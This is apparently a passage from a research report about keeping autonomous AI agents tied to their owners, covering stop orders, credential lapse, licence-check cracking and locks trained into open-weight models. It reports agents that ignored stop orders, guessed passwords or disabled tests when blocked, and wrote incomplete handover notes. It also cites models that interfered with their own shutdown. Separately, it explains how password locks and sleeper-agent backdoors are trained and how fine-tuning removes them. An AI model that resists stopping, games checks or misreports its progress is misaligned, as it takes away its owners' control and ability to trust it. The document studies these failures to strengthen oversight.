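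Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often it happens. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents also had more freedom, and more contact with strangers, than the software's makers recommend.

As a partial remedy, Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent chat account number into the agent's instructions. The number identifies the owner only on that chat service, and these agents could edit their own instructions. It would be safer for the owner to sign important orders with a key and for a program the model can't alter to check the signature.

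It makes sense to accept weaker evidence that an order comes from the owner when the order is to pause the agent than when it is to renew the agent's authority, change its owner or delete files. If an impostor tricks an agent into pausing, the real owner can start it again. But an impostor who becomes the registered owner can lock the real one out and keep renewing the agent's authority.

### What happens to an agent without an ID

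An ID that names an owner keeps an agent tied to that owner only if services refuse agents without a valid ID. The proposals differ on whether services should do this.

| Proposal | What the ID tells a service | Treatment of an agent without a valid ID |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Which instance it is, with further details that may include the user | Keeps access, perhaps with a limit on how fast it can act |
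| Hadfield and colleagues | That a registered owner exists, with more on request | Each service decides, with stricter rules for riskier actions |
| Ganesan | Which person signed the agent's mandate | Gets no access token |
| Drake | That this is the same agent as before | Each service decides |

A service that deals only with agents can easily insist on an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that this is harder for a service that also deals with other kinds of users. South points out that an agent operating a web browser can look almost exactly like the person it works for. If a website turned away agents without IDs, some would pose as people, and the website would then have to ask its visitors to prove they were human. Hadfield and colleagues count this as a drawback of any ID system. Turning away agents without IDs is more practical for services that already check who their customers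 are, such as banks and some cloud companies.

Suppose the hobbyist had registered the agent before walking away. A buyer complains that a lens never arrived, and the registry forwards the complaint to the hobbyist, who doesn't read it. The agent keeps answering email. The registry could also use the complaint to test whether the owner is still there, and mark the entry as lapsed if no reply came within three weeks. If Google refused agents with lapsed entries, the agent would then lose its mailbox, even if it had never missed a payment.

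## What an agent should do when its authority lapses mid-task

Expiry, a missed heartbeat or revocation can end an agent's authority partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving a company's 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies them in batches of 1,000 and deletes them from the old database as it goes. When its authority lapses, it has copied 50,000 records and deleted 25,000. No data is lost, but neither database is complete, and any program that still reads the old one will fail to find a quarter of the customers.

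The agent could respond in four ways.

| Response | What it needs in advance | State of the records afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A log, kept outside the agent, of what it copied and deleted | Both databases incomplete until someone repairs them |
| Finish the step | A definition of a step, and authority that lasts until the step ends | Current batch finished, both databases still incomplete |
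| Undo the work | Permission to write to the old database and delete from the new one | Old database complete, new one empty |
| Hand over to a person | Somebody available with the right access, and an accurate account of progress | Depends on how soon that person acts |

Undoing everything means copying 25,000 records back to the old database and deleting 50,000 from the new one. Only the copying is urgent. Once the old database is complete again, the work is in a safe state, meaning it can be left unattended without causing further harm, and the extra copies in the new database can be deleted later.

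A better plan would keep the migration in a safe state almost the whole time. If the agent copied all 100,000 records before deleting any, the company could interrupt the copying at any point and still have a complete old database. Deleting the old records could be a separate task that needs its own approval and starts only after every program has switched to the new database. The company would have to store two copies for a while and keep them consistent.

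An agent that knows when its credential expires can also avoid starting a ten-minute batch with six minutes left. That doesn't help with revocation or a lost heartbeat, which come without warning.

### Making a stop take effect

Agent software often fails to stop at once. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents against four conditions: nothing requiring approval happens while a run is paused, rejected actions never happen, resumed runs do not repeat actions, and nothing takes effect after a cancellation. None of the frameworks met all four.

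Five of the frameworks could ask a person to approve an action in advance. In all five, the request paused only the action awaiting approval, and parallel actions went ahead. The migration agent could be waiting for approval to delete one batch while it deleted another. When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

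Even a single command can keep running after an order to stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The program immediately reported the command as aborted, but it ran to the end in all three trials.

Work that an agent has passed to other services is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an owner who cancels a task, gets confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit. But a queue at another company has already accepted a job from the agent and can still run it. Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at the service that makes the final change, to refuse any job relying on the withdrawn authority. In their small test suite, late jobs got through when the owner only cancelled the task or withdrew authority centrally, but were blocked when the service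 had a fence.

The fence should not block work that somebody else has authorised. If two owners share a worker program and one withdraws, Zhu and Wang let the program continue only on the other owner's authority. If a service offers no way to check what is still pending, they record the shutdown as indeterminate.

### Transactions, sagas and checkpoints

A transaction groups several changes so that a database applies either all of them or none. If the agent's authority lapses partway through a transaction, the database can discard the changes made so far. A transaction across two databases needs a coordinator, which sends both a message to prepare the change and then a message to make it. If the coordinator loses its authority between the two messages, the databases may keep the affected records locked until somebody intervenes.

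*Cordon* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. It holds back outside effects, such as emails, until the end, then checks the agent's authority and releases them or abandons the task. A lapse halfway through wastes work but leaves no outside effects to undo. The method doesn't suit a task where the agent needs a reply to its first email before it can write the second.

Longer tasks can use a saga, an approach that *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga divides the work into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. Suppose the lens-selling hobbyist's agent takes a payment, buys postage and emails a tracking number. If it then has to back out, it sends a correction, cancels the postage and refunds the buyer, in that order.

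Sending the correction doesn't undo the email, and some actions can't be usefully compensated for at all. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that designers classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the last group. Designers should also choose the compensating actions in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a model asked to work them out after a failure may choose the wrong action or supply the wrong details.

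A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which the agent or its replacement can resume. The difficulty is usually in knowing whether the last step before the interruption took effect. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. A payment may have gone through just before the connection failed, in which case an agent that retries will pay twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank can recognise a repeat, but this works only if the bank keeps track of the numbers.

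Researchers have barely tested these methods on agents that have lost their authority. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that offered any way to roll back an agent's work, and none that measured how well an agent's outside actions could be undone after its authority lapsed.

### A permission for cleaning up

Compensating actions need authority, which the agent has just lost. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. The owner could grant this at the start, as a limited permission that becomes usable only when the main authority ends. For the migration, it might let the agent copy the 25,000 deleted records back to the old database within 30 minutes, and do nothing else.

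Even such a narrow permission can become a loophole. If the agent maintains the list of deleted records, it can add false entries and so write any data into the old database. An agent with unlimited power to refund buyers can use refunds to send money to an accomplice. If the agent can start new work during the clean-up, it can create more to clean up.

The reserve also lengthens the exposure window. If an agent loses its main authority 41 seconds after its parent stops and then has 30 minutes for clean-up, it keeps some authority for almost 31 minutes.

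To close these gaps, the service should keep the list, allow each repair only once and refuse to extend the deadline. It should cap refunds at the original payment and send them only to the card used for that payment. Better still, the database's operator could run a short fixed program to do the repairs, and the agent would need no reserve. That works for copying records back, but a person should handle any clean-up that requires judgement.

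### What a drone does when it loses contact

Aviation has long had to plan for a similar problem, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot is still in the air. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a lost-link procedure as measures fixed in advance to keep the flight safe. If the link can't be established, the flight must end. The aircraft signals a lost link to air traffic controllers with transponder code 7400. The FAA moved the notice into its standing orders in April 2017. Under the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations*, applicants may have to submit their lost-link procedures before they fly.

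The safest action depends on the drone's location and the weather. Landing immediately may be sensible over an empty field but not over a motorway. Flying home may be safe unless a storm has moved into the drone's path since take-off. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper, calls for procedures that get the aircraft down safely even if the weather changes. Busy airports are particularly difficult because their published arrival routes usually don't connect directly to the published approaches to the runway. Controllers normally guide aircraft across that gap, so a drone needs a plan for crossing it without their instructions.

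Other people also need to know what a drone will do when it loses its link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* observed that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made the aircraft less predictable for controllers. The US is still working on its rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, which were under federal review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

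The migration agent's plan should likewise depend on the stage it has reached. Before the first deletion, it can stop. After that, somebody has to restore the missing records if other programs still rely on the old database. Once every program uses the new database, deleting any remaining old records can wait. A warning on both databases would serve the same purpose as code 7400, for example by signaling the billing program not to close the accounts of customers it can't find.

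Unlike a drone's operators, the company doesn't have to trust the agent to follow the plan. A database can refuse the agent's requests while another program does the repairs, but nobody on the ground can take over a drone without a link, so the drone has to carry out its own procedure.

### Cutting off too soon or too late

As with heartbeats, a longer time limit means fewer false cut-offs but a longer exposure window. The best limit depends on how much harm false cut-offs and longer exposure would each cause.

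Suppose an agent has 20 network faults a year that last longer than 40 seconds, two of which last longer than ten minutes. Each false cut-off costs $500 in repairs and lost work, so a 40-second limit costs $10,000 a year and a ten-minute limit costs $1,000. If the agent truly loses its authority once a year, the longer limit gives it an extra 9 minutes and 20 seconds to act without authority. The longer limit is therefore cheaper unless the agent would do more than about $960 of damage a minute during that time.

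If transactions and a tested clean-up program reduce the cost of a false cut-off to $50, the break-even point falls to about $96 a minute. Making an agent safer to stop therefore justifies stopping it sooner. An agent that could wipe a whole database in its first minute needs the short limit anyway, because an average doesn't reflect the worst case.

Sometimes stopping is dangerous. If an agent that monitors a patient's oxygen level goes silent, a nurse may assume all is well. Bucci and colleagues allow exceptions to failing closed for such systems, but the agent needn't keep all its powers. It could keep reading the sensors and raising alarms after losing permission to change a drug dose. In a chemical plant, a simple controller with fixed limits could take over a valve and confirm that it was working before the agent lost access. If no confirmation came by a deadline, an alarm would call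 a person.

An owner who dislikes interruptions has a reason to label every agent safety-critical. The hospital or plant should therefore decide which functions qualify and test what happens when the agent becomes unavailable.

### What models do when refused or told to stop

Current models often keep working when something blocks them. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions like those companies use, such as limited internet access and read-only folders. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1% under the strictest rules. The share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, but the share that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Runs that hit the internet restrictions averaged 10.5 blocked attempts.

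Persistence was often the right choice in that experiment, because the agents could still finish by a permitted route. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also studied obstacles that only a person could remove. Eight models tried to repair software but met obstacles such as files they couldn't edit. In 98.6% of these runs the agent collected enough evidence to show it was stuck, usually within about eight steps. It then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents tried to guess passwords or disable tests, always after they had enough evidence to stop.

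Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The effect varied by model. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model handed the problem over in only 19.7% of blocked runs, while GPT-5.6 had stopped before the limit even without the tool. In ten runs, the agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared after a retry.

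The agents' handover notes nearly always described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. In the half-finished migration, progress matters most, because whoever takes over has to know which records the agent deleted. The databases' logs are a safer source for this than the agent's note. A note is also useless if it goes to an owner who has died, which is another reason to name a deputy.

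Explaining a refusal can also reduce repeated attempts. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a small Qwen model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 forbidden actions. When the software explained what was missing, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. A service that refuses an agent should state that the agent's authority has ended, because a generic error looks like a fault worth retrying. The program running the agent can also limit retries. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Claude Code counts refusals and asks a person after a set number.

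More capable models don't necessarily heed a tool's refusals better. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused unanswerable questions. With this tool, three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, declined 83.7% of these questions, up from 24.4%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. The tool refused because information was missing, so the models may respond differently when they lose permission.

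In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) ordered agents to stop during a short server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. They didn't mention the order when it appeared in a command's output. When it came as a message, they always acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials. Munirathinam also cites earlier research in which some models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task.

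In a further test with six models, agents left to obey the stop order themselves did so in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, stopped in at most five of its 20 trials. When the surrounding program ended the run as soon as the order appeared, all 120 runs stopped. The program's design guaranteed that result, but it shows how much depends on whether the model or something outside it enforces the stop. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an agent take the smallest step needed to reach a safe state. If the model chooses that step, this is another clean-up permission without a fixed limit.

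### Work that outlives its session

An agent's authority is often unclear because the person who granted it has logged out. Suppose an employee starts the migration on Friday afternoon and goes home, and the agent works through the weekend. Guidance for companies generally leaves them to decide whether the agent's credentials should expire, pass to someone else or need new approval.

Ending an agent's authority when its owner logs out would prevent useful overnight work, but leaving it unchanged would let the agent make irreversible changes while nobody was watching. Reid and colleagues favour authorising the agent again at each privileged step, especially after a delay or handover. For example, the agent could copy records all weekend but wait until Monday for permission to delete them. Surapani and colleagues warn that renewing an expired token doesn't by itself re-establish the purpose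 of the work, so the person approving the deletion should also see the original request.

The authority granted for a task should also end when the task is finished. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for actions that valid credentials still permit after their purpose has ended. If the copying finishes at noon on Saturday and the credential lasts until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent keeps its access for 45 hours with no work to do. The database could cancel the credential once it confirmed that every record had arrived. The credential would still need an expiry date, because a migration that fails may never trigger the cancellation.

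## What happened to software that checks its licence with the maker

Software companies have tried for decades to make programs on customers' computers stop working when the company withdraws permission. Anyone tethering an AI agent on a machine they don't control faces the same problem, so the companies' record is a useful guide to how long such checks last.

### What the program sends and what comes back

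An early method was the product key, a string of characters that the buyer types in. The program tests the key against a formula and sends nothing to the maker, so a buyer can share one key with any number of people.

Product activation requires a program to check its licence with its maker. When someone installs Windows, for example, it sends Microsoft the product key and information about the computer's hardware. If Microsoft's server accepts the key for that machine, it returns a confirmation, and Windows unlocks itself. Later activation systems contact the maker more often.

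| Design | What the program sends | What comes back | What stops the program when permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Product key and hardware details, usually once | Confirmation for that machine | Nothing, unless the confirmation has an end date |
| Periodic check | Licence details, every few days or weeks | New permission with an end date | The program's own code, once the date has passed |
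| Always-online check | Proof of a valid login, throughout use | Approval to continue | The program's own code, when approvals stop |
| Work done on the maker's server | The user's actions | Results the program can't produce itself | The lack of results |

In the first three designs, the server grants or refuses permission, but code on the customer's machine controls whether the software runs without it. These checks are therefore self-enforced, even though they involve a distant server. In the fourth design, the maker can stop doing its part of the work.

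A periodic licence check leaves a window in which withdrawn access still works, just as an agent's credential does. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) links to a report that PlayStation has apparently added a 30-day check to newly bought digital games. If the console checked a licence just before Sony withdrew it, the game could run for another 30 days.

Players can't easily tell the last two designs apart, because both kinds of game stop working when the connection ends. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026) explains that some games, particularly single-player ones, go online only to authenticate the player and protect copyright. Many popular games also use the connection to bring large numbers of players together, run events and deliver updates.

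### How long the checks lasted

A crack is an altered version of a program that runs without its licence check. Irdeto's Denuvo software makes PC games much harder to crack. According to McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, Denuvo was for a long time the only way to keep a big new game off private piracy sites. Without it, copies reached those sites within minutes of release and soon spread to public ones.

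Denuvo's protection has lasted anywhere from almost no time to several years. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that six well-known games were cracked on 5 and 6 September 2026, including Mortal Kombat 1, which had been on sale since 2023. Among newer games, Pragmata was cracked after a month and LEGO Batman almost immediately after its release. These cases come from news about successful cracks, so they leave out any games that nobody has cracked.

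One person, known only as voices38, made most of the recent cracks. PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* counts 33 Denuvo games that voices38 cracked between 14 October 2025 and 4 August 2026, and gives an average cracking time of 9 to 10 days. But 33 cracks in 294 days is about one every nine days, so this figure seems to be the average gap between cracks rather than how long each game had been on sale before it was cracked.

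### What a few weeks are worth

*Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (2024), by William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina, estimates how much revenue a publisher loses when a game's Denuvo protection is cracked. It covers 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and December 2022 on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), the study found that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less than it would have with Denuvo intact. The loss is 5% if the crack comes six weeks after release, and almost nothing if it comes after twelve.

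Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes that Volckmann had no direct sales figures, so he used player counts and user reviews instead. Press reports differ on the average loss. Slashdot gives 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

His method relies on the timing of cracks being random, according to a passage TweakTown quotes from the study. If crackers target the most popular games first, the timing isn't fully random, and the estimates may partly reflect differences between popular games and others. The data also end in 2022, before voices38 began. If more games now lose their protection in the first week, more publishers face the larger loss.

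A check that eventually fails can still benefit publishers, because most of their sales come early. Volckmann concludes that publishers could drop Denuvo after twelve weeks "with minimal losses", and might win over customers who dislike it. InternetUA reports that publishers such as Square Enix often remove it after about six months to stop paying for it.

A tether must still work when the owner disappears, which may be years after the agent started. Twelve weeks of protection would be a success for a publisher, but it would be of little use for an agent whose owner loses interest in the second year.

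### Why one crack is enough

Suppose a million people have a copy of a protected program, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being both able to remove the check and willing to share the result. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With five million people, the chance that at least one of them breaks the check is over 99%. Everyone else only has to download a file, so it hardly matters that the check would stop almost all of them. According to InternetUA, pirates depended almost entirely on one cracker, voices38, for Denuvo games until a second, 0xZeOn, returned in September 2026.

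The same applies to popular software for running agents. If the developers add a thirty-day timer, one user can publish a version without it. Cracking Denuvo takes rare skill, but many agent frameworks are open source, and deleting a timer from readable code takes very little skill. A coding agent could probably do it on request.

Because so few people can crack Denuvo, the company has tried to stop them through the courts. On 14 September 2026 it sued voices38 in California over 26 games, without knowing who voices38 is. VGC reports that the complaint lists a Discord ID, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts, which may help Denuvo identify voices38. Denuvo wants damages and an order that also covers future games.

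Sobiraj (2026) reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that another group, DenuvOwO, announced it was stopping after Denuvo's owner went to court. But voices38 wrote on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal", and had already cracked more games than the complaint listed. Legal pressure can reduce the number of new cracks, but it doesn't remove the copies people already have.

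Some local checks last for years. Mortal Kombat 1 had been on sale for about three years before the September crack, probably because Denuvo was hard to remove and few people were trying. An obscure agent's timer might survive even if it were easy to remove, because nobody would bother to publish a version without it.

### What the maker keeps on its server

A customer's copy of an online game lacks the parts that run on the maker's server, and removing the licence check doesn't supply them. According to the European Commission, games of the late 1990s and early 2000s ran mainly on players' own machines, even when several people played together, but modern games increasingly rely on company servers.

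Makers of ordinary software can also withhold what they have not yet delivered. From October 2006, Microsoft required people to prove that their copy of Office was genuine before they could download certain updates. A copy that failed the check could still open documents.

Keeping a function on a server protects it only until somebody builds a replacement. Building one is usually more work than removing a check, because the builders have to reproduce what the server did. The European Commission finds that when a publisher closes a game's servers, players are more likely than the publisher to keep the game going, either by reverse-engineering it or by building private servers.

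A pay television broadcaster can give each customer a different decryption key, which lets it identify a leaked key and cancel it. Cancelling keys doesn't help if a customer rebroadcasts the decrypted programme, because viewers of the rebroadcast need no key. Similarly, Google can refuse an agent's next request for mail, but it can't recall the messages the agent has already downloaded.

The evidence that server functions last longer is weaker than the evidence that local checks fail. There are dates for dozens of Denuvo cracks, but no comparable record of how long server functions lasted before someone replaced them. The European Commission's examples also concern games that their makers had already abandoned, so they don't show how often players replace a server that is still running.

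### What the checks cost honest users

A program that needs a server's permission stops when the server fails. If a licence server works 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year, and an always-online game stops for every player during those hours. If the game instead checked every 30 days and did not retry, an outage would block only about one player in 80 over the year. As with heartbeats, less frequent checks lengthen the exposure window.

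Letting software run when it can't reach its licence server would avoid interruptions during outages, but it doesn't help when the server returns a wrong result. In August 2007, a mistake at Microsoft caused its servers to label thousands of genuine copies of Windows as counterfeit.

A shutdown does more damage than an outage. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) reports that when Ubisoft withdrew its racing game The Crew in April 2024, everyone who had bought it lost access. The single-player part also stopped working, according to *Stop Killing Games erreicht Brüssel* (Ben, 2026). A French consumer group took the matter to court in March 2026.

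The closure led to a campaign called Stop Killing Games, which has since documented hundreds of shutdowns. The European Commission lists several reasons why publishers close servers, none of which depends on whether the customer has paid. The game may no longer make enough money, licences for music or trademarks may cost too much to keep up, or the company may want its staff on another project.

The campaign's petition to the EU gathered more than 1.29 million signatures. It asked for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when support ends, for example by releasing an offline version or letting players run their own servers. Consumer groups pointed out that games that go online only to authenticate the player could easily keep working, because they need nothing else from the publisher.

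In June 2026 the European Commission refused to propose such a law, calling it disproportionate. It cited publishers' intellectual property, the cost of the work and the security risks of games that nobody maintains. It also pointed out that buyers may already be entitled to a partial refund. For example, if a customer paid for five years and the publisher closes the game after four, the publisher owes the price of the fifth. In *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), it promised talks on a voluntary code of conduct by the end of the year.

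The Stop Killing Games campaign has since turned to amending the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). A Californian bill with similar aims failed a committee vote, according to Holt's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* (2026).

The same thing could happen to agents. Suppose the hobbyist's agent checks with a start-up's server every day and stops if it doesn't get permission to continue. If the start-up goes bankrupt and the server shuts down, the agent stops even though its owner still wants it to run. The hobbyist then has a good reason to delete the check, and may not replace it.

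The start-up should arrange in advance for another company to take over the server. The owner could also name a second verifier when setting up the agent. The offline version that campaigners want for games would be the wrong remedy here, because it would give every user an agent without a tether.

### Where agents differ from games

Pirates remove a licence check because they want to play a game without paying. Most people who neglect an agent have no similar reason to remove its timer. Suppose 1,000 agents lose their owners in a year, and ten of those owners had already deleted the timer. Even if anyone could remove it, the timer would still stop the other 990. But the ten are more likely to be agents that somebody wanted to keep running, so the 99% success rate may overstate how much harm the timer prevents.

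Game buyers have no reason to keep a licence check, which helps the seller and burdens the buyer. But many agent owners would want a tether even if nobody required it, because it lets them stop an agent that is spending too much or sending embarrassing email.

This advantage is smaller if people share modified versions of the software. An attentive owner who finds the timer annoying might publish a version without it, and thousands of others might install that version for convenience. Some of them will later die or lose interest, leaving agents that have no timer even though their owners never removed one. Developers can reduce this risk by making the timer less annoying, for instance with several warnings and one-click renewal.

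Like online games, most agents depend on outside services. A single-player game can run without them once someone has removed its licence check, but the hobbyist's agent still needs a mailbox to answer buyers.

But an agent's services are often easier to replace. Players who lose a game's server have to rebuild it, often without the maker's help. The hobbyist could open an account with another mail provider in a few minutes and lose only the old address and its messages.

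An agent that runs an open-weight model at home is closest to the single-player game. The technical difference is that a skilled person can find and change the instructions that check a game's licence, whereas a developer could try to train an agent's check into the model's weights, where no single line of code contains it.

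## Building the check into an open-weight model

When an agent runs an open-weight model on its holder's machine, a developer can put a check in the program around the model or in the model's weights. The program could, for example, stop calling the model once the owner has been absent for thirty days. To put the check in the weights, the developer could train the model to refuse work, or do it badly, unless its input contains proof that a valid owner still wants the agent to run.

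A check in the program is ordinary code that the holder can delete. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that came with a filter to replace offensive pictures with a blank image. Users could remove the filter by deleting a few lines, and someone posted a tutorial on Reddit promising to show them how in five seconds. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the general point that when people run a model themselves, nobody else can control what goes into or comes out of it.

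A check in the weights is spread across millions or billions of numbers, but someone who has the weights can change how the model behaves without finding those numbers. They can do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on a small set of new examples.

### Training a lock

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide their abilities from anyone without a password. They wanted to know whether safety testers could uncover hidden abilities. They trained each locked model in three steps.

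1. A strong model and a weak model answer the same problems.
2. The researchers build two sets of examples. One pairs each problem and the password with the strong model's answer. The other pairs the problem without the password with the weak model's answer.
3. They train the strong model on both sets.

If *x* is a problem and *p* the password, the training data are

{(*x*, weak answer)} ∪ {(*p* + *x* + *p*, strong answer)}.

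In 80% of the examples without the right password, Greenblatt and colleagues inserted a wrong one. Otherwise the model might have learned to accept any extra text as the password.

For a tether, the first set would show the agent working when it has a valid proof. The second would show it declining to work when the proof is missing, out of date or meant for another agent. Declining is safer than imitating a weaker model, since a weakened agent might keep spending money and send lenses to the wrong addresses.

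In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse medical questions unless the standing instructions contained a key of ten random tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Other questions needed no key. The version based on Llama 3 made the right decision 99.8% of the time, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.2 to 63.9.

Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys, and the models refused every time. But the keys were random, so it is very unlikely that any was almost right. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that near misses matter. Its models were trained to answer questions that began with a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", which made up 90% of the examples, and to say they didn't know when there was no wake phrase. Without the phrase, the locked models answered fewer than 5% of questions in most tests, though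 GPT-4o mini still answered 19% of one medical set.

However, when the wake word was "Vivid", the words "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each unlocked the model at least 99.8% of the time. The invented name "SylphicMind" was harder to unlock with similar words, but "EtherealMind" still worked. Unlike ordinary password software, which rejects any difference, a trained lock can respond to words with similar meanings.

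These experiments assume that an attacker can only send text to the model. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) makes the same assumption. It presents a more robust lock for chatbot companies that want to charge extra for features such as maths. He et al. consider password locks too easy to evade and share. Fewer than 5% of attacks got past their lock, and the model lost less than 7% of its usefulness. Their results don't show what would happen if a customer had the weights.

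### What a model can't check for itself

A language model is a poor verifier because it only receives and produces text. It has no clock or network connection of its own, and no memory of earlier calls except what the surrounding program gives it.

Checking a digital signature takes exact arithmetic on numbers that are sometimes hundreds of digits long, and one wrong digit makes the result wrong. Ordinary software does this almost instantly, and a model could call it as a tool. But on a home computer, the holder controls the tool and can make it report every signature as valid. The holder can also give the model a false date.

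A trained check depends on input from the surrounding code. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) describes a model trained to check whether a user may see some information or run an operation. The model uses permission labels assigned to the user, so something outside the model has to establish who the user is.

A password needs no arithmetic, but it doesn't expire. Liu and colleagues list their fixed key as a limitation where credentials need frequent updates. Suppose a developer trained a model to accept 120 keys, one for each month of ten years, and the owner released a new one every month. In June, the model could reject January's key only if it had the correct date. Someone with January's key could keep using it by telling the model it was still January.

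This weakness matters less if the owner has disappeared, because nobody is trying to deceive the model. An agent that answers email reads dates all day. If its model had learned to stop working when those dates fell after 2028, an abandoned agent would probably stop even without a timer. But a buyer who mistyped the year might stop it early, and every copy of the model would expire at the same time, including those whose owners were still using them.

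A separate check is also better at keeping unauthorised requests out. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write database queries for users with different permissions. Adding a second step to check each query against the access rules made refusals more precise and let through fewer forbidden requests. Training the permissions into the model gave a better balance between safety and useful answers. For a tether, letting an unauthorised agent continue is usually a more serious error than stopping an authorised one, which favours the separate check. It can also run on a machine that the holder doesn't control.

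### How little training removes a lock

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock their models by fine-tuning them on good answers, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full answer.

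Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. If a developer put separate locks on an agent's email and payments, unlocking one could therefore unlock the other.

The researchers could often unlock the model without good examples if they could tell right answers from wrong ones and reward the right ones. This failed on tasks where the locked model almost never produced a right answer.

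Greenblatt and colleagues had added these locks to finished models, which might have made the locks shallow, so they also trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Those models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still a small number. The researchers hadn't tried to make any of the locks resist fine-tuning, so a designer who did might do better.

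Instead of unlocking the model, the hobbyist could replace it with an unlocked one of similar ability, and the agent would keep its memory, as in Zhao and Zhao's trials. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue that companies achieve little by restricting access to their models if an equally capable open model is available. A lock in the weights would work only if every good alternative had one too.

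### Why the sleeper agents kept their secret

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) seems to suggest the opposite. It trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. The method was much like password-locking, since both used paired examples with and without a trigger, so it may seem odd that the behaviour was so much more durable than password-locking.

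The main difference is that someone retraining a locked model sees it fail on every ordinary request and knows what it should do instead. The safety trainers were meant to work without knowing the trigger, and the models already behaved well on most of their prompts, so there was little to correct.

In standard training, an example pushes up the model's score for the right answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to that answer. If locking the model lowers *p* from 0.99 to 0.01, 1 − *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.99, and the push becomes 99 times as strong.

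Greenblatt and colleagues describe the contrast in similar terms. In *Sleeper Agents*, the aim is to change what a model does when given a trigger its trainers don't have, whereas with a password lock it is to bring out good performance without the password. A tether that refuses by default is like the password lock, because whoever holds the model can see the refusals and train against them.

A developer could reverse the design, so the agent works normally until it reads a secret stop phrase. The owner could then stop a runaway agent by emailing it the phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning might not remove this behavior, since the holder wouldn't know which phrase to train against. But this is a form of revocation, so it does nothing if the owner has died. It might also work only once, because the holder could find the phrase in the agent's mailbox afterwards and block it. If other agents used the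 same phrase, anyone who learned it could stop them too.

### Training a model to resist retraining

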